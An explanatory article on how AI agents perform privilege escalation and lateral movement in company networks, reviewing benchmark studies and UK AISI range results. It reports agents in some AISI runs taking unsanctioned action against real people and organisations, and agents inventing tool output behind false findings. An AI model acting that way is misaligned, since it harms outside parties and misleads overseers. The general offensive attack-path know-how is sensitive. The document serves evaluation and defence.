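# Privilege escalation and lateral movement by AI agents in enterprise networks

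## What are privilege escalation and lateral movement?

Privilege escalation and lateral movement are two things intruders do once they are inside a computer network. Privilege escalation is gaining more rights than the organisation gave to the account or process in use. Lateral movement is using access to one system to gain access to another. Both start from a foothold, the first system or account the intruder controls. In a large company, the foothold is rarely valuable by itself. It may be a receptionist's laptop or a web server that holds only public pages, while the payroll database, the backups and the accounts that control other accounts are elsewhere. An attack path is the sequence of accesses that leads from the foothold to such a target.

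People used to find attack paths by hand, with the help of scripts. Some now leave much of the work to AI agents, which are language models that act in repeated steps through tools such as a command line, a browser or a cloud interface. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that by November 2026 it had responded to numerous incidents involving such agents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA assesses that attackers who use agents still rely on the old techniques and target the old weaknesses, but work faster, hit more organisations and try a greater variety of attack paths. The older terms for describing intrusions therefore still apply.

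### Where the two steps sit in an intrusion

The usual reference for that vocabulary is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour published by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE (2026) describes the catalogue as grounded in real-world observations. ATT&CK sorts behaviour into tactics (why an attacker acts) and techniques (how). According to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part on enterprise networks now has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Older texts count 14 tactics because, according to the April edition of *Updates* (2026), MITRE has since split "defense evasion" into stealth (hiding) and defense impairment (breaking the security tools).

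Two of MITRE's fifteen tactics, reconnaissance and resource development, cover preparation. Initial access is gaining a foothold, execution is running malicious code, and persistence is keeping the foothold. MITRE then lists privilege escalation, stealth, defense impairment, credential access, discovery and lateral movement. The remaining tactics are collecting data, controlling the compromised machines from outside, stealing the data, and doing damage.

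Inside a network, the middle tactics on the list repeat in a loop rather than occurring once in sequence. The intruder looks around (discovery), finds a password (credential access), uses it to enter a second machine (lateral movement), and gains administrator rights there (privilege escalation). Those rights let the intruder read passwords that were previously out of reach, and the loop starts again with more access.

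An intruder escalates privileges by gaining a higher level of rights, which can happen entirely within one machine, and moves laterally by going from one system to another. Lateral movement may bring no new rights, as when an intruder moves between two laptops as the same ordinary user. MITRE's *Privilege Escalation* gives examples of elevated access that include full control of an operating system, local administrator accounts, and any account that can reach a specific system or perform a specific function. By that standard, a clerk's login counts as elevated if it can approve payments. In cloud services, escalation and lateral movement often happen together, because taking on a different role changes the intruder's rights and opens new systems at the same time.

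MITRE lists nine techniques for lateral movement, only one of which is defined by a software flaw. Most of the others misuse ordinary network functions, so much of the traffic from lateral movement looks like normal work. For example, an intruder may log in to a remote system with a valid account, take over a real user's session, or send a colleague a deceptive message from a trusted account.

### What links a company's systems

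A credential is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, key, token or certificate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists ten definitions in its glossary, most of which tie an identity to something that a subscriber holds. One broader definition covers services and devices as well as people, which is the sense that matters in a company network. NHIMG, an industry site about software accounts, distinguishes the credential from the identity it proves, since an organisation can replace or expire the credential without changing the identity. An intruder therefore usually needs only a copy of the credential. For instance, MITRE notes that a stolen session cookie can get past some forms of multi-factor authentication because the user has already passed the check.

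Companies link their systems so that one credential works in many places. Windows networks usually do this with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across a whole network (called a domain). An employee can log in to any of several thousand machines with one password, and the IT department can change a setting on all of them at once. A domain administrator account has full control of the domain, and so of nearly every Windows machine the company has. Tests of intruders therefore often treat gaining one as the end point.

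With single sign-on, one identity service authenticates a user for dozens of web applications, much as Active Directory does for Windows machines. An application can also associate several outside identities with one account, which NIST's *Glossary* calls account linking. An intruder who controls any of those identities may then be able to get into the account.

Much of the traffic on a company's network involves no person. A backup program, for example, has to log in to every server it copies. It does so with a machine identity, which is an account used by software (also called a service account or non-human identity). Because no one is there to approve each login on a phone, the program needs a credential it can read without help, and an intruder who takes over the program's machine can often read it too. Cloud providers meet the same need with roles, which are sets of permissions that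 a person or program can take on. A rented server commonly has a role attached, and an intruder who controls the server gains that role's permissions.

Shared services for building and distributing software also connect machines, because their purpose is to put code on them. A build service turns source code into programs, and a package service supplies components that many teams include in their own software. Anyone who controls such a service can use it to put their own code on other machines. MITRE lists central deployment tools and shared code repositories among the means of lateral movement.

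The last link joins a company's own servers to its rented cloud services. A company with both, connected by network links and shared identities, runs a hybrid environment. It typically copies its Active Directory accounts to the cloud provider so that staff need only one password. An intruder who steals that password from an office laptop can try it in the cloud, and MITRE lists this as a sub-technique.

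Companies set up these links deliberately because work would be slower without them. They can't simply remove the links, but they can narrow them by applying least privilege, which means giving each account only the rights its work requires.

### Network routes and identity routes

An intruder normally needs both a network route and an identity route to get into a system. The network route is a connection that the network permits from a machine the intruder already controls. The identity route is a credential that the target accepts. A password for the payroll server, for example, is useless to an intruder who can't connect to it.

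Several controls act on network routes. Segmentation divides a network into zones and allows only chosen connections between them, usually with a firewall. Microsegmentation does the same for individual machines or workloads. Egress control restricts which outside destinations a system may contact. Least privilege and separate accounts act on identity routes instead.

A software flaw can replace either requirement. If a service has a flaw that lets strangers run code on its machine, the intruder needs no credential but must still be able to reach the service. A flaw in the firewall, or in a machine that relays traffic between zones, can allow a connection that the company meant to block. Any of these flaws is a zero-day if the software's maker doesn't know of it when the intruder uses it. MITRE also counts it as lateral movement when malicious software travels on removable media to machines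 with no network connection.

The two routes can combine even when no system has a flaw. For example, a company has ten systems, five in an office zone and five in a server zone. An intruder controls one office laptop and can use the account on it.

Suppose first that the network is flat, meaning every system may connect to every other, and that the same account works on every system. Each of the other nine systems is then reachable in one step.

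Now the company puts a firewall between the zones and permits only one of the 25 possible connections between an office machine and a server. The account is still valid everywhere. The intruder logs in to the other four office machines, one of which has the permitted connection. From that machine the intruder enters the connected server, and from there the other four servers. The intruder can still reach all nine systems, but all traffic to the server zone must now pass through one point, which the company can watch.

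Finally, the company keeps the firewall and gives each zone its own accounts. The intruder's account now gives access to only the four other office machines.

| Network | Accounts | Permitted pairs between zones | Other systems reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | One, valid everywhere | 25 | 9 |
| Firewall with one connection | One, valid everywhere | 1 | 9 |
| Flat | Separate for each zone | 25 | 4 |
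| Firewall with one connection | Separate for each zone | 1 | 4 |

The table includes one more combination, separate accounts on a flat network, where the intruder again gets only four systems. In this example the accounts do all the limiting. The firewall is still needed, because the example leaves out the two things that most often go wrong. If one of the servers runs flawed software, every office machine can reach it on a flat network, but with the firewall they can reach it only if it is the one connected server. And if a server administrator once logged in to an office machine and left a credential behind, the intruder may find it and get past the separate accounts. All nine systems are then reachable again, and the firewall's one watched connection is the only obstacle left. CISA accordingly recommends both segmentation and least privilege, along with prompt patching and stronger login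 checks. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agency regards none of these as enough on its own.

### Why agents suit the work

A language model by itself only produces text. To act on a network, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. The law firm Reed Smith, summarising government guidance of May 2026, similarly describes an agent as a model with its own inputs, tools, permissions, outside data sources and memory.

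The harness matters a great deal. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The typical account had used Anthropic's model, Claude, for 16 ATT&CK techniques. The account they rated most dangerous, which belonged to an espionage group, had used it for 30, but several low-risk accounts had used it for more. They attributed the espionage account's greater risk to the group's harness, which let the model chain one stage of an attack to the next without waiting for a person. The risk score is Anthropic's own and draws partly on Claude's judgement, so its exact values deserve little weight, but the technique counts don't depend on it. The version of ATT&CK they used had no entry for such chaining. The October 2026 version added AI-focused and AI-enabled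 techniques.

Finding an attack path is a search. At each system, the intruder has some credentials and some permitted connections. Most combinations of these lead nowhere, but each success adds new ones to try. A skilled human gets bored or becomes too expensive to employ long before trying them all. If each candidate path has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent paths works is $1-(1-0.02)^n$, which is about 18% for ten paths and 87% for a hundred. Real paths are not independent, since one sensible password rule can close many of them at once, but an actor that can make many attempts with little effort can do well even when each attempt is unlikely to work.

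Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, similarly argues that being obscure no longer protects anybody, as Zorz reports. Roth says skilled attackers used to be scarce and focused on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scanning. Computing time is cheap, so agents can comb through an obscure company's custom applications, forgotten subdomains and old code.

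However, persistence can expose an agent, because every failed attempt can leave a trace. Zorz writes that current attack tools give up stealth for speed, and CISA tells defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity. It is also unclear how many attackers had used agents this way before 2026. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues examined, only 54 had used Claude for lateral movement. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify and could see only what people did with one company's models, so the figure is weak evidence about attackers in general.

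To find out what agents can do, rather than what attackers have so far asked them to do, researchers mostly use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising or measuring attacks and defence. Many of these tests assume breach, meaning that the agent starts with a foothold inside the network. They also set a token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write during one attempt. A score means little without this budget, because a larger one lets the agent try more approaches.

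## How well do agents take over test networks in academic studies?

Academic work on this question began with tests on a single computer. In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) connected a language model to a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine and let the model run commands without human involvement. The study tested only privilege escalation because there was no second machine to move to. According to netidee's *How We Got Here?* (2026), a progress post on the research, the motive was a shortage of penetration testers, who attack an organisation's systems with its permission and report the weaknesses.

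Small models that run on an organisation's own hardware appeal to testers because sensitive data stays inside the organisation. They also matter to defenders, because no AI company can monitor their use or cut anyone off. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) reports that small models in earlier studies succeeded on only 8–16% of standard Linux privilege escalation tasks. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model that anyone can download, reached 83%. Probst and colleagues tested five techniques for making small models more reliable, and those that had a model review its own results helped most. The small models' main difficulty was finding weaknesses rather than exploiting them.

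Training has since closed much of the gap. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes a model with only 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Its developers trained it on recorded attempts at automatically generated exercises, then rewarded it whenever an automatic check confirmed success. On 12 scenarios not used in training, it succeeded 93.3% of the time within 20 rounds of interaction. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), it costs less than a hundredth as much to run as Claude Opus, which did about equally well. An attacker therefore no longer needs a frontier model to exploit familiar kinds of weakness on a single Linux machine.

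Privilege escalation on a single machine is relatively easy to automate. As He and colleagues point out, the agent can inspect everything that matters and success is easy to check. Even ChainReactor, a conventional planning program with no language model, rediscovered 16 known escalation paths on rented cloud servers. In a network, however, the agent sees only what it has reached so far, and it may not need a password from one machine until many steps later, on another.

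### The first network tests, in 2025

Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, tested five models on Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a free practice network of five Windows servers in three domains, with weaknesses planted throughout. They ran an assumed-breach test in which the agent worked without human help in a harness they had built, and looked at which accounts it could take over.

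The agent took over user accounts, for example by obtaining data protected with a weak password and then cracking the password. In lateral movement, it managed only what Happe and Cito call initial exploration. The project's notes, copied on the software index ecosyste.ms, list one model at about $11 an hour. Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about $2 an hour and did worse, and DeepSeek-V3 cost about ten cents and did not get into many accounts. Deng, Liu and colleagues later ran the same harness for *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), but counted whole machines taken over instead of accounts. In the best of three attempts, the agent took over one of the five machines with GPT-4o and two with GPT-5.

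*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, all with known weaknesses. One network recreates the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, in which intruders entered through two public web servers, found passwords stored there in plain text, and used them to reach the databases behind them. The agent worked from an attacker's machine and had to take over other machines along the way. It succeeded if it obtained at least one critical asset, such as the contents of one database.

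Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks when given a command line and instructions written with an expert's help. The same model succeeded in 37 when it used Incalmo, the harness that Singer and colleagues designed for the purpose. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. The success measure is lenient, because an agent that steals one database out of dozens gets full credit. Anthropic also notes, in its account of an earlier round on ten networks, that those networks were undefended, which made them easier to take over.

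All these 2025 scores are out of date because GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 have since had stronger successors. A result such as "two of five machines" is therefore not a reliable measure of what agents can do now. The studies are still useful for their findings on harnesses and why agents fail.

### Larger networks and newer models

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) reports results from eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. An attack path runs through 43 of them, and the other 113 are decoys, because most of what an intruder finds in a real company doesn't help them get further. Anyone can use these networks, unlike The Last Ones, the simulated corporate attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute.

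The agent got only the address of an entry point, so it had to break into the first machine before it could move to others, a harder start than assumed breach. Each agent made three attempts per network, with a limit of 500 steps and two hours. To score, it had to leave a marker file on a machine, in a protected folder if the task required full administrator rights.

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, took 31.7% of the targets on average. The published percentages fit a total of 41 targets, not the 156 machines, so 31.7% would be 13 targets. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 15.0%, after Liu and colleagues left out 12 attempts in which it refused to continue. Four Chinese models averaged between 5.7% and 13.0%. GPT-5.5's attempts averaged 85 minutes and about 37 million tokens.

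Agents can easily repeat an attack, but on these networks repetition helped GPT-5.5 less than a simple calculation would suggest. Its score rises from 31.7% to 43.9% if a target counts as taken when any of the three attempts took it. If every target had been equally hard and every attempt independent, the score would have risen to $1-(1-0.317)^3$, or about 68%. So GPT-5.5 tended to fail on the same targets each time. Part of the reason is that an agent can't reach a machine deep in a network until it has taken the ones in front of it.

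Agents sometimes completed long sequences of steps. In one network, GPT-5.5 broke into a reporting application, gained full rights on that machine and found a website administrator's password in a local database. It used the password to enter a second network segment, where it took over the website's server and gained full rights. It then entered a third segment and took over another machine through a flaw that exposed private files. It did not take over the last system because it never found the credentials for it.

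Scores on GOAD have risen much further. In February 2026 Deng and colleagues reported that their own agent, PentestGPT v2, took four of the five machines with either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, and the same four in each of three attempts. Four rival agents on the same models took at most two. A typical attempt with GPT-5.2 lasted about three hours and cost $28.50. PentestGPT v2 failed to take the server controlling the top-level domain. It worked out a way in but reached its token limit.

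The highest GOAD scores come from October 2026. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), dos Santos tested nine models in a harness called NeuroSploit. Each model began with an ordinary employee's login, and all nine gained control of all three domains. GPT-6 Astra was fastest, at 118 minutes and about $125, and Claude Opus 4.6 was slowest, at 182 minutes and about $72. The main measure was the share of 14 planted kinds of weakness that the agent confirmed. Seven models confirmed all 14, and the other two scored 96.4%. The results are medians of three runs.

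There are good reasons to discount this result. Dos Santos, the study's sole author, also built the harness. NeuroSploit contains separate written instructions for 22 kinds of Active Directory work and seven longer attack paths, so a perfect score partly measures how well those instructions match the lab. For some techniques, the agent got credit for proving that it could take the last step, even though it didn't take it. The paper also reports the number of runs inconsistently, giving three per model in one place and, for the runs without the harness, nine in another. Even three runs per model is a small sample, since an agent that succeeds half the time will succeed three times in a row one time in eight.

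Still, control of a domain is a fairly unambiguous result, and it fits the direction of the February figures. The scores of 100% on GOAD and 31.7% on the networks of Liu and colleagues don't show that agents tripled in ability over the summer, because the GOAD agents had newer models, a working login, specialised instructions, up to eight hours and no crowd of decoys. They also attacked Windows domains, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

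### A real network, but mostly a search for flaws

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) compared ten professional testers with several agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid. Older agents did worse than most of the professionals. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional.

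The comparison was mostly a contest in finding flaws. Participants earned points for vulnerabilities they could prove, with more for difficult and serious ones, and nobody had to reach a particular target deep in the network. An agent could do well by checking thousands of machines for weak ones without ever using one to get into another. The comparison is therefore good evidence that agents could search a large real network well and cheaply, even with 2025 models, but weak evidence about lateral movement. Its ranking, like the other scores from that year, covers models that newer ones have overtaken.

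### Why agents failed

Deng and colleagues read the logs of 200 failed attempts by five agents. In 42% of them, the agent had the right idea but could not carry it out because it lacked a tool, got a command wrong, misread the output or didn't know enough about the technique. In the other 58%, it had what it needed and had already used its tools successfully, but lost track of how to proceed.

Better tools would have prevented 68% of the failures on web puzzles of one to three steps, but only 21% of those on GOAD, where an attack takes five to ten steps across several machines. Even an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten in a row only 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). In a 2025 test cited by He and colleagues, agents averaged 0.41 out of 1 on separate stages of an attack but completed fewer than 6% of whole attacks unaided.

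Agents most often got lost because a credential they had found early on was no longer in view when they reached the system that accepted it. This accounted for 18% of all failures. A model works from a running record of the attempt, which fills up with tool output. When Deng and colleagues tested the effect of this, accuracy fell from 94% to 78% once the record took up 60% of the available space, and to 61% at 80%. Singer and colleagues had found the same clutter in 2025. Losing a credential is especially harmful to lateral movement because a stolen credential is often the only way to get from one machine to the next.

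Agents also judged badly which leads to follow. Some kept at the first idea they had. In one practice task an older agent made 47 attempts to crack a password, although a flaw in the login page would have let it in without one. Others went on exploring and never attacked anything. Deng and colleagues trace both habits to one cause, which is that agents can't tell whether a path needs three more steps or thirty. I'd add nothing to that diagnosis except that decoys punish it heavily:

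 Liu and colleagues saw agents spend many steps on machines that had no weakness to exploit.

Agents also made the opposite mistake of abandoning a lead that had just worked. In one network, an agent had to take over a company wiki's server, search the wiki for credentials, use them to read source code in another system, and find a new flaw in that code. None of the six agents completed the path, because they took over the server but then failed to search the wiki properly. Liu and colleagues gave the same cases to PentestGPT v2, which had taken over four of GOAD's five machines, and it failed in the same way.

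When dos Santos ran three Claude Opus models without NeuroSploit, 28% to 47% of their findings were false. Of 104 false findings, 39 rested on tool output that the model had invented or embellished, 35 on error messages it had misread as success, and 30 on untested credentials it had assumed would work. A human tester can lose time checking a false finding, but an agent moving through a network may plan its next steps around access it doesn't have.

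Lin and colleagues likewise found that agents produced more false positives than people did, and that agents struggled with graphical interfaces, which much of the administrative software in companies uses. The later network studies worked mainly through command-line tools, so they can't show whether newer models have overcome this problem.

### How much the harness changed

Three of the studies compared how a model performed in a specialised harness and in a plain one that gave it little more than a command line.

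| Study | Model | Measure | Plain harness | Specialised harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Networks where it took a critical asset | 3 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | GOAD machines taken | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| dos Santos | Claude Opus 4.8 | Planted kinds of weakness confirmed | 54% | 100% |
| dos Santos | Claude Opus 4.6 | Planted kinds of weakness confirmed | 21% | 96% |

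These effects are large and consistent with how the agents failed. When Deng and colleagues added the parts of their harness one at a time, better tools raised the score on web puzzles, but the number of machines taken over in GOAD stayed at two. The gains on GOAD came from help with planning and memory. Singer and colleagues found that even a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, succeeded in most of their networks when it ran in Incalmo. Dos Santos concludes that the harness matters more than the model.

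That conclusion goes too far, because nearly every score in NeuroSploit is at or close to 100%, which leaves no room for differences between models to show. Without the harness, coverage rose from 21% with Opus 4.6 to 39% with Opus 4.7 and 54% with Opus 4.8. Better models can also make a clever harness less necessary. Deng and colleagues compared five older harnesses on web puzzles. Scores ranged from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5, a narrower spread in relative terms. Many of the older harnesses made up for weaknesses, such as a short memory, that are less severe in newer models.

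Testing a model without a harness can therefore badly understate what a prepared attacker could do with the model. But a harness tuned to one lab may perform much worse elsewhere, as PentestGPT v2's failure on the wiki path suggests.

### Had the models already seen the answers?

GOAD and solutions to it are public, and every standard copy has the same planted weaknesses. A model trained on a solution might reproduce the attack path instead of finding it, in which case its score would overstate what it could do in an unfamiliar company's network.

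Agents do sometimes recall answers from memory on other tests. A study described by He and colleagues compared the same agent on old capture-the-flag puzzles, where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text, and in live competitions with new ones. The study found 71 cases in which an agent had recalled the answer. Without those cases, the average success rate fell by 29%. A network is harder to memorise than a puzzle because the agent still has to carry out every step, but knowing where to look helps considerably. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 which weaknesses their networks contained, its score rose from 31.7% to 46.3%.

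Deng and colleagues concede that public walkthroughs may have inflated their results on retired practice machines, but argue that their improvements concern planning, which doesn't depend on knowing a particular weakness. Stronger evidence comes from a live competition they entered between May and August 2025, with 13 newly released machines and no published solutions. Their agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, compromised ten machines, including all eight rated easy or medium but neither of the two rated hardest. Memorized solutions can't explain that success at breaking in and escalating privileges. The targets were single machines, however, so the question remains open for lateral movement.

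Dos Santos doesn't discuss the objection, but the runs without NeuroSploit bear on it. In those runs, none of the three Opus models confirmed the planted weaknesses in GOAD's certificate system or in the trust between its two groups of domains, so they did not reproduce a full solution from whatever they had read about GOAD. With NeuroSploit, they confirmed both. NeuroSploit's written instructions cover both weaknesses, so some of the answers may have come from the harness, whether or not they were also in the models.

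This doubt applies less to the networks that Liu and colleagues built, because they were new. GPT-5.5 took about a third of the targets there. Liu and colleagues have now also published those networks, so the same doubt will apply to any model trained from now on.

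## How far do frontier models get through a simulated corporate attack?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, keeps its main practice networks private, so models are unlikely to have read a solution in advance. The best known is The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company. AISI has tested several generations of models on it, and the results show how quickly agents have improved on the same network.

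AISI started with capture-the-flag puzzles but found them too narrow. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that a typical puzzle runs on a handful of Linux containers that can all reach one another, so a quick scan reveals every target. It has few false leads and rarely any monitoring. An intruder in a real company does a lot of tedious, often fruitless exploration, and Ghanem thought the important bottlenecks for models were probably there. AISI therefore moved to purpose-built networks. In a testimonial on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI thanks the security company for its expertise in designing and building them.

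### How The Last Ones works

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes The Last Ones as having about 20 machines on four subnets, which are separate sections of a network. It is an assumed-breach test, in which the agent starts with initial access and has to gain full control. Ghanem said AISI's ranges start after the break-in because intruders have many ways of getting in, and the team wanted to know what a model would do once inside.

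The designers arranged the weaknesses in a fixed sequence. AISI scores a run by how many of the 32 steps the agent completed, and its charts mark nine milestones, ending with full network takeover, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that AISI told the agent whether it had completed the task but gave it no signal of partial progress. The agent therefore had to judge for itself whether a lead was worth pursuing, which Deng and colleagues found agents do badly.

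AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. Its earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, put the figure at 14 hours, so the human comparison is rough.

Each run against the 20 machines can use up to 100 million tokens. Most of these are repetition, because the model rereads its record of the attempt every time it acts, and McFadyen and colleagues count that input as well as everything the model writes. If the record averages 100,000 tokens, the budget allows about 1,000 actions. In the nearly identical set-up they describe for other tests, the harness replaces the older part of the record with a summary once the record exceeds 130,000 tokens. This lets the run continue, but the summary could omit a password the agent will need later.

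AISI's cyber tests also normally gave agents open internet access and ran with the developers' misuse filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report* (August 2026). The scores therefore show what the models can do under these conditions, and a customer using the public version of the same model might get much less. During a range exercise in July 2026, agents in 10 of 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In response, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It had resumed most testing by October, with tighter control of internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

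### From two steps to full takeover

AISI's first published comparison covered seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. None finished the range, even with 100 million tokens.

The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that those steps represented only about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole attack. On average, the expert would need about 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and about 48 minutes for each of the last ten. The share of steps completed therefore overstates how much of the work a model has done when it stops partway.

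Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the simulated attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 was next, averaging 16 steps at the same budget. The three complete runs account for much of the difference, since Mythos Preview's other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps. Mythos Preview often got stuck in the middle of the range too, but it could complete the attack when it got past that point.

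In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later saved version of Mythos Preview, which finished the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

| Model | AISI's results published | Tokens per run | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early 2026 | 10 million | 1.7 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | 10 million | 9.8 steps on average |
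| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 100 million | 16 steps on average, no complete run |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100 million | 22 steps on average, 3 of 10 complete |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 100 million | 6 of 10 complete |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 100 million | 3 of 10 complete |

With only ten attempts, a model that finishes three could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Two equally good models would differ by three or more completions roughly a quarter of the time, so the increase from three to six is weak evidence by itself that the newer checkpoint was better. AISI's other range provides better evidence.

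That range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the equipment that runs physical machinery in a plant. Its seven steps are hard. The most recent of the first seven models AISI tested averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower either, but the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI cautions against reading the first checkpoint's failure as a sign that the model is weak at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. Many industrial sites have a similar office network connected to their machinery.

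By July 2026, The Last Ones was almost too easy to be useful for comparing the best models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI's chart that month showed GPT-5.6 Sol in first place, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, with both nearly completing the range. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes Mythos 5 as a modest improvement over Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, but even a large improvement looks modest when scores are near the maximum. AISI had predicted in April that ranges without defences would stop distinguishing between the strongest models, and it has since built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers one of these, Zero Energy.

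### What a larger token budget buys

In AISI's first comparison, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%. The operator had to pay for the extra tokens but needed no particular technical skill. AISI saw no plateau and expected Mythos Preview to improve further beyond 100 million tokens.

Larger token budgets brought diminishing returns. Progress was log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps. A tenfold increase took Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to 16, a gain of about six. If that rate held, Opus 4.6 would need several hundred times the 100-million-token budget to average 32 steps. Nobody has tested a budget near that size, and the later steps are harder, so the true figure could be much higher. Mythos Preview, released two months later, averaged about six more steps than Opus 4.6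 on the same budget.

Newer models also make better use of extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that the gap between successive generations widened at large token budgets, so a test with a small budget can miss much of the progress between them. They also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones using the same total budget. Splitting the budget helped least on tasks where the environment keeps its state between actions. Those were software and mathematics tasks, but a network also keeps its state, and an agent that starts again has to retake every machine it had already compromised.

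Based on advertised prices, AISI calculated that a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. Twenty hours of a professional tester's work would cost $1,200 at the $60 hourly rate that Lin and colleagues used for comparison. These costs aren't directly comparable because neither Opus model ever finished the range, but at $85 a run, an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

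### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download open-weight models and run them outside their developers' control, and users can often remove any training that makes them refuse harmful requests. The delay before these models match the best closed ones therefore gives defenders some time to prepare.

In July 2026, AISI put the lag of open-weight models behind frontier models at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate puzzle-like tasks, on which the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from the ranges, where GLM-5.2 got as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the separate tasks but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

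Open-weight models lag further behind in moving through a network than in exploiting single weaknesses. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from the step counts whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. AISI also treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It says its tests probably understate the open-weight models' abilities slightly, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

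Lower prices offset some of the disadvantage. AISI estimated that a full run of the range costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although hosting costs vary. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.6, but the extra runs may add little if the model stalls at the same place every time.

If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, counted from April 2026, one would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of projection. The open-weight models it tested had caught up with the progress of early 2026, but that doesn't show whether later ones will also match the much larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that spring.

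### How long a task can a model complete?

AISI also tracks progress in a way that doesn't depend on its small number of ranges. It estimates how long each of its separate cyber tasks would take a human expert, then works out a model's time horizon, which is the length of the longest task the model would complete 80% of the time. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

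In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, publishes results on software tasks that imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

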